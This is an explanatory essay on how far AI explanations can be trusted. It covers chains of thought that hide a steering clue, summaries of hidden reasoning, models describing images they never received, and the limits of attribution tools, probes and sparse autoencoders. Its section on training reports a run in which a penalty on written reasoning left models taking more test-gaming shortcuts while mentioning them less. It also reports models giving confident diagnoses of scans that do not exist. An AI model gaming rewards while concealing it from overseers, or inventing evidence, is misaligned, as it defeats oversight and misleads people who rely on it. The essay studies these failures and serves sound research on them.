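Reasoning that determines the answer can still conceal an influence. Zaman and Srivastava showed that an unmentioned clue can act through the text, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced this effect sentence by sentence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 the clue that a professor favours a certain wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the clue raised the model's chance of choosing that option by more than ten percentage points. For each, they found one chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

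They then took the first sentence of that chain of thought, attached it to the same question without the clue, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of runs that ended in the professor's answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for the change. Without the clue, the model continued from the borrowed sentences rather than immediately rejecting them as mistaken.

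Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check, and the clue shifts each of them slightly. In their full set of chains of thought, the word "Wait", which often signals rechecking, appeared 30% less often when the model was given a clue.

Small shifts in individual sentences of reasoning can add up to a large shift in the decision. Suppose a model writes eleven sentences, each of which independently favours either approving or declining a loan, and then goes with the majority. If each sentence has a 50% chance of favouring declining, the model declines half the time. If something about the applicant raises that chance to 60%, the model declines about 75% of the time. Every sentence may still be true and relevant, and none would look odd to a loan officer.

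The same team found a similar pattern in hiring. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Certain kinds of sentence in the model's reasoning reliably changed the outcome. For example, a remark that the candidate's earlier job was more senior than the one on offer made an interview less likely. The candidate's name affected how often the model wrote some of these sentences.

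On the nudging account, a model can leave something out without intending to hide it. A chain of thought contains what helps the model reach an answer, and naming the professor usually doesn't help, so the model doesn't do it. But much written reasoning doesn't seem to help either. If researchers can cut a text short without changing the answer, usefulness can't fully explain what the model writes. A partial reply is that checking an initial answer is useful even when that answer was right. This doesn't explain why a model writes a respectable argument for an answer that a clue has largely decided. One conjecture is that training on problems that do require reasoning teaches the model a style of writing that it then uses everywhere.

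The experiment doesn't show how common nudging is, because the researchers chose questions on which the clue worked and chains of thought that left it out. A clue can nudge the model's choice of sentence only if the model can work out, without writing anything down, which sentence would favour the hinted answer. This is consistent with METR's finding that complicated clues appear in the text but simple ones may not.

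### How training can remove the mention and keep the behaviour

A model that is rewarded for good results during training sometimes finds a way to get the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. Developers call this *reward hacking*. Such shortcuts are often mentioned openly in models' chains of thought, which can tempt developers to penalise mentioning them.

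*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

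| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by more than half and concluded that the penalty was working, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Even a reader who counted each admitted shortcut once would therefore have recorded an improvement.

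An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose a shortcut always scores 1 point, an honest attempt averages 0.6 because some attempts fail, and mentioning a shortcut deducts 0.5. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then scores 0.5, less than honest work, while taking it without mentioning it still scores 1. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it favours taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the displayed reasoning.

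Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, rather than something else about the run. However, the drop comes from a single small run that Google analysed afterwards, and shortcuts were measured only indirectly, by features of a solution that suggest one. The model also continued to mention most of its shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

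A lender could make the same mistake with good intentions. In the model that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, religion occasionally appeared in the written reasoning when it affected a decision. If the lender penalised its model for every such mention, the mentions might stop while the gap in approval rates stayed the same, leaving the lender without its only written evidence of the bias.

### Summaries

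Users of the leading commercial models usually don't see the full chain of thought. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google either hide it entirely or return only a heavily condensed summary, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. The hidden reasoning the researchers examined was more detailed than the summaries.

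When readers see only a summary of a model's reasoning, a clue that changed the answer may be missing from the reasoning itself or lost in the summary. Suppose a clue changes a model's answer in 100 cases. If the reasoning mentions the clue in 60 of them and the summaries keep 70% of those mentions, readers see the clue in 42 cases. In the other 58, they can't tell from the summary whether the reasoning mentioned it.

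A summary is also likely to drop hesitations, because they add length without changing the conclusion. But in Boppana's experiment hesitations were more common when the model was unsure, and in Macar's they became rarer when a clue was steering the reasoning. Leaving them out can make the reasoning look more confident than it was, and it removes evidence the reader could have used to judge whether the model was unsure or being steered.

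Few studies have directly measured how accurate the summaries are, but Young found a gap between twelve models' chains of thought and their final answers that gives some idea of what a shorter text can lose. In a second analysis, he took 10,506 cases in which the models followed a misleading clue and checked whether the chain of thought and the final answer each contained words related to the clue.

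| | Answer mentions the clue | Answer omits the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the clue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits the clue | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The clue almost never appeared in the answer alone. If mentions in the two texts were unrelated, it would have appeared only there in about 4% of cases.

Models left some kinds of clue out of their answers more often than others. When the clue was a professor's opinion, it appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, and in the reasoning alone in 38.7%. When the clue was information from unauthorised access, it appeared in the reasoning alone in 62.7% of cases. Models may learn to leave out of their answers whatever would look bad there. Young hypothesises that rewarding only the final answer in training could produce this gap between reasoning and answer without any intent to deceive.

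The word search is crude because it counts any use of "pattern" as a mention of a visual clue and any use of "source" as a mention of metadata. A final answer is also not a summary of the reasoning, and a model that writes summaries could be instructed to keep anything unusual.

### Reasoning about images that were never there

Some models write convincing reasoning about evidence they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time described details of the missing images, with no sign of doubt, in more than 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in model testing, most did so in 90–100% of cases.

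The details were specific, including car number plates, expiry dates and nodules in the brain. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photograph, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was a common answer, but diagnoses of disease were more common and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the model could still describe the mole and give a diagnosis.

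Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote about real images. The problem didn't show up in accuracy scores either. On six standard tests of image understanding, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy when given the questions without the images.

The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. The model learned which answers tend to go with which wording. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading image model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

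This doesn't show that models ignore images when they have them. If a model can guess the answer from a question's wording, the test is flawed, and a model that guesses when the image is missing may still use the image when it has one. But the written reasoning doesn't show whether the model guessed or used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't settle this, so the researchers had to compare the model's responses with and without the image.

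Training can remove some of this behaviour. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training stopped models from describing blank images, but some still answered when the question came with a different image of the same kind, such as another scan. The training also made the models refuse some questions that came with the correct image.

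## Can heatmaps and attribution scores miss what a model relies on?

Attribution tools don't depend on a model's written account of its reasoning, but their scores can still mislead because there are several reasonable ways to define how much a feature mattered, and different tools use different definitions.

### How the tools compute their scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain why a model labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME takes these steps:

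1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, using no more than a set number of patches.

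The fit minimises

Σ weight of copy × (model's output for copy − formula's output for copy)²

and each patch's coefficient in the formula is its score. The formula only has to match the model near this one photograph. To check the scores, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, and it found over 90% of the words that mattered. They also point out two limits. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even near the photograph, no linear formula will describe it well. And a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole image, which a selection of patches can't capture.

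Heatmaps for images often use gradients instead. An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog", and the gradient is the rate at which that score changes as one pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, coloured each pixel by the size of its gradient:

heat at a pixel = largest value of |∂(class score) / ∂(pixel value)| over the colour channels

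A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel. The resulting maps tend to be noisy, so many people prefer Grad-CAM, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. Grad-CAM uses the grids in a late layer that record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. It averages the gradients over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values, which produces a coarser, smoother heatmap. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. This helps when the model's confidence is already so high that small changes to the image hardly affect the score, because the ordinary gradient is then close to zero even for the parts of the image that mattered.

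Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The score of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, *n* is the total number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features in *S* come first and *i* comes next. The second is the change in output from adding *i* to the set, so the sum is the average change over every order. A model with 17 inputs has 131,072 possible sets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample of them.

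Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their type that meet three conditions, including that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The proof doesn't specify how to calculate *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill in values for them.

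### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The *conditional* version of SHAP fills in the missing features with values from people who match the applicant on the known ones. The *interventional* version uses values from everyone. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but suggested the interventional calculation as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

When features are closely related, the two versions can disagree badly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example with two features. Call them postcode and income band, and let each be 0 or 1. The model's output is simply the postcode, and it doesn't use income at all. In the data, half the applicants have 1 for both features and the other half have 0 for both, so postcode always matches income. For an applicant with 1 for both, the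 average outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two possible orders, so each feature's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

| Version | Postcode's score | Income's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 |
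| Interventional | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

The conditional version gives income half the credit because an applicant's postcode can be inferred from their income. The interventional version correctly gives income no credit, but computing it requires running the model on applicants with postcode 0 and income 1, and with postcode 1 and income 0, and no such applicants exist.

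These impossible applicants can determine the scores. Suppose a second model outputs the income band, and a third outputs 1 only if both features are 1. For any real applicant, all three models give the same output, but the interventional scores for postcode and income are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. These differences come entirely from inputs that never occur, and a developer can exploit this to hide a bias. Real data are rarely this extreme, but *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that with two correlated features, some of the points the interventional version uses lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate.

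Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management because it avoids unrealistic inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional scores better showed loan applicants what to change to get a different decision. For biologists looking for real causes in their data, conditional scores found more of the true features when the model itself used only a few. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that applies the interventional calculation only to realistic inputs. This compromise can't help in the postcode example, because no realistic input separates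 the two features.

Neither version is a reliable test for discrimination. Suppose the second feature is ethnic group instead of income. Interventional SHAP gives it a score of zero, even though everyone in one group gets an output of 1 and everyone in the other gets 0. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that giving a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use can be seen as an advantage of conditional SHAP. Such a score can reveal that another feature is acting as a proxy, as neighbourhood did for race when American lenders practised redlining. But the conditional score would be 0.25 whether the model used ethnicity or only postcode.

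### What a score implies about changing an input

People often use attribution scores to predict how changing an input would affect a model's output. An applicant declined for credit wants to know whether paying off some debt would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing when used to answer such questions.

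A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender's model predicts default from debt payments alone, and gives an applicant a 48% risk when its average is 22%. SHAP scores have to add up to the difference, so debt gets a score of +0.26. Two models with the same two figures would give debt the same score, but they could respond differently to a change in debt. In one, the risk is still rising at the applicant's level of debt, so paying a little off would lower it. In the other, the risk peaks at a slightly lower level, so paying a little off would raise it. The applicant can't tell from the score which model the lender has.

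The theorem extends this to models with many features. It applies under these conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average. Also, if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary over a range around this case, and some of the comparison cases lie outside that range.
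- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near this case with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Someone then uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near this case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let *sensitivity* be the test's lowest rate of correct answers among models that fit the first description, and *specificity* its lowest rate among models that fit the second. The theorem states that

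sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof adjusts the model's behaviour far from the case, which changes the score without changing how the model behaves near the case.

This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is linear, for instance, most attribution methods describe it correctly. But the problem also affects models that aren't contrived. For one family of very simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method did noticeably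 better than guessing.

The SHAP score of +0.26 correctly describes how far this applicant's risk is from the average, but it is a mistake to treat it as a forecast of what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't valid in general.

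Their alternative is to make the change and see what happens. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input. If the smallest change in output that matters is ε and the feature can vary by up to δ, then *n* random trials detect an effect of that size with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same approach needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

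### Tools that disagree

Because the tools measure different things, they often rank the same features differently, as SHAP and LIME did for Pratama and Tseng's credit model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared several methods using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On images, LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP ranked the patches similarly (0.90), but they agreed less on tables and text. The correlation was 0.001 between two methods that score individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

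Agreement between explanation tools can be less reassuring than it looks, too. Lundberg and Lee showed that their general-purpose version of SHAP is a form of LIME with a particular choice of weights, so a lender who runs both and gets similar results doesn't have two independent checks. LIME's results can also vary between runs, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that LIME's procedure introduces, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise.

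A ranking can also change when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap strongly, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose postcode and income carry nearly the same information, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on postcode and the other on income. A faithful ranking puts postcode first for one model and income first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that keeps the same order for both is wrong about one of them. The only other choice is to tie the two features, which makes the ranking incomplete.

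The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The result doesn't rule out ranking the features of one particular model correctly. But a lender that retrains its model every few months could turn down the same applicant twice and give a different main reason each time, with each reason accurate for the model in use at the time. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes them more stable, but it tends to leave overlapping features nearly tied, and the average may not describe the model that made the decision.

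### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

Heatmaps were popular by the late 2010s, and people often judged them by eye. A map for a picture of a bird looked right if it outlined the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test of whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions ought to change completely.

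Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave an ambiguous result. The positive and negative scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

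In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. An edge detector uses no trained model, but its output looks much like a convincing heatmap.

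Later work made the results for individual methods less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. It used pictures built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, so a map that outlines that object may be reasonable for almost any network.

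Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a classifier designed to show which parts of an image it uses, and found that HiT's maps changed considerably when its weights were scrambled. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that. A program that used the network's weights to generate a random pattern would also pass, because new weights would produce a new pattern. Passing therefore shows only that a heatmap depends on the network in some way, although failing is good evidence against it.

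### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A more demanding test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the heatmap reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with several tasks, including estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to every training image from the youngest group, so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. Sound models switched less than 10% of the time.

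They compared heatmaps with a score for visual similarity, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results included:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
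| Faulty and sound models' maps of an X-ray without the tag, against each other | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlight the tag when a model relies on it. But the second row is nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag for models that ignore it. In a similar task with dog breeds, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal one for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). For the blurred background, no method reliably showed the fault even when the researchers knew what to look for.

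The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and examines only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert her. The 0.75 for guided backpropagation fits that conclusion, but the 0.37 for plain gradients is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' plain-gradient maps did differ.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. For each of several planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images of shapes. They then trained another program to tell from a single heatmap whether the model that produced it was faulty. On models it hadn't seen, the program was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise over the whole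 image, compared with 50% for guessing. So the heatmaps contained information about the fault, often in a form that people couldn't see. However, the program had learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag has no such examples.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who didn't know about the planted signals gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw no explanations and 3 when they saw heatmaps. The heatmaps made them more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned about possible signals and used a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a model responds to a concept the user specifies.

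### Shortcuts the tools have exposed

In several cases attribution tools have revealed serious faults that accuracy scores did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The attribution tool LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57% when the researchers tested it on web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained without many of the suspicious words, scored lower on the original test (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). People recruited online, without machine learning expertise, could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations, even though the worse one had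 scored higher on the original test.

In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier to label any animal photographed on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The ten included two mistakes, a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is much easier to recognise in a heatmap than a slight blur, and the two mistakes already pointed to snow.

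The best-known medical case involves models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that such models were highly accurate. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models and found that they relied heavily on medically irrelevant features. Heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but they also highlighted the left and right markers that technicians place on X-rays, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.

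The researchers had reason to be suspicious before they made any heatmaps. The 408 X-rays showing COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while more than 112,000 without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the markers, could therefore perfectly separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it. When the team tested the models on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models lost as much, so excessive complexity wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist, so it didn't come from infections that are invisible on an X-ray.

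They then tested whether changing the highlighted features changed the model's output. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving the COVID-19 image's marker to the healthy image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and only four of the random patches had a larger effect. Moving the healthy image's marker to the COVID-19 image divided the odds by about 280, more than any random patch did. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, but they show that the highlighted features could change the output, which the heatmaps alone couldn't establish.

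Testing at a new hospital wouldn't have been enough either. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible shortcuts, including a patient's sex and position, were as easy for a model to detect in the Spanish images as in the original ones. A model that used them could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

The type of heatmap affects how much an investigator notices. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied two types to X-rays from Leeds hospitals that a model had correctly identified as COVID-19. The coarse Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The study describes this only as a possible sign of shortcuts. Seriously ill patients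 are more likely to have wires and tubes, so a model could use them to guess who has the disease. It could also respond to them slightly and still base its answer on the lungs. To find out which, an investigator would have to remove the wires from the image and run the model again.

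## Do tools that read a network's internals give firmer assurance?

A neural network processes a loan application in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. If religion affects the lending decision, these numbers must carry some information about it, even when the written reasoning doesn't mention religion and no attribution tool scores it. Researchers with access to the network can read the activations or change them while the model runs. But they need tools to interpret thousands of numbers, and each of the main tools has produced convincing findings that were wrong.

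### Probes

The probe that Boppana and colleagues used to predict R1's answers is one of the oldest of these tools. In its simplest form, a probe computes

probability = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To look for religion in the lender's model, researchers would record activations for a few thousand applications, fit *w* and *b* to the applicants' known religions, and test the probe on applications it hadn't seen.

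A probe's high accuracy shows that the applicant's religion is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A model processes every sentence it is given, so traces of the applicant's religion may remain in the activations even when religion has no effect on its decisions. In 2021 Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data chosen so that a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, didn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. Low accuracy is weak reassurance too, because the model may store religion in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

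A large probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success with the real ones is poor evidence about the network.

Another control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heatmaps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes and several other tools can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions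 without correcting for chance.

Neither control shows whether the model uses the information the probe has found. To test that, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

### Changing an activation

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on applicants A and B, copies an activation from A's run into B's, and checks whether B's decision changes. Copying the whole activation transfers everything the layer holds about A at that point. To test religion alone, the researcher copies only the part that lies along one direction, *v*:

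new activation = *h*(B) + [*v* · (*h*(A) − *h*(B))] *v*

Even if the decision changes, the model may not normally use *v* to take religion into account. A small invented model shows how this can happen.

Suppose one layer holds two numbers for each applicant. The first is 1 for members of a minority religion and −1 for everyone else, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every real applicant, but later layers would add 20 percentage points to the estimated risk for each unit of it. This model treats both groups alike. Applicant A, from the minority, has the activation (1, 0), and B has (−1, 0). Now let *v* be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives

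(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and B's risk jumps by 20 points. The patch has turned a difference that the model ignores into a change in a number that never varies in ordinary use. Bad luck isn't needed to land on this direction, either. An automatic search for the direction with the largest effect on the output would choose exactly this diagonal.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. They found it in real language models and in a constructed example, and also showed a case where patching a direction gave a sound result. Two controls reveal the illusion in the invented model. Copying A's whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the risk unchanged. Copying only along (0, 1), the part of *v* that later layers read, also leaves the risk unchanged, because A and B both have 0 there.

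Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad. They showed that it counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its patches. The reply makes it harder to dismiss a finding merely because part of the direction has no effect on later layers. But the fact that a patch changes the decision still doesn't prove that it shows how the model decides, and the invented model is a counterexample under any definition of an illusion.

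Interventions can still be useful for changing a model rather than explaining it. For example, researchers have edited activations to reduce racial bias in models that assess mortgage applications. But a lender who wants to know whether religion affects decisions can find out more directly by changing the religion in the application.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces a list of candidates. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

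*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d*s are the directions, usually called features, and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one activation. A language model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for that feature, such as "religious affiliation". To score the label, researchers mark words in new passages and ask a language model to judge, from the label alone, which passages have the right words marked.

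A list of readable features with high scores does not necessarily show which concepts a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the feature labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

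The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word in the input with fresh random numbers every time it occurred. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word. Such a feature is easy to label, but it does not depend on the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few.

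The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title describes the problem as one with the scores, which fits the evidence better. An autoencoder may describe a random network quite accurately if the network only passes words along.

Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite one in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones, and another in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones. Their own smallest models also showed a gap, but it narrowed as the models grew, which is a drawback for using these scores on large commercial models.

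Some researchers now doubt that this second network is necessary. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most neurons in modern models are already understandable, and that researchers misread early examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. He finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in improved versions of a well-known image network. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly rather than through an approximation of it. They would still need the comparison with random weights, since a neuron can be easy to label even if it does nothing the network learned to do.

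### Translating activations into text

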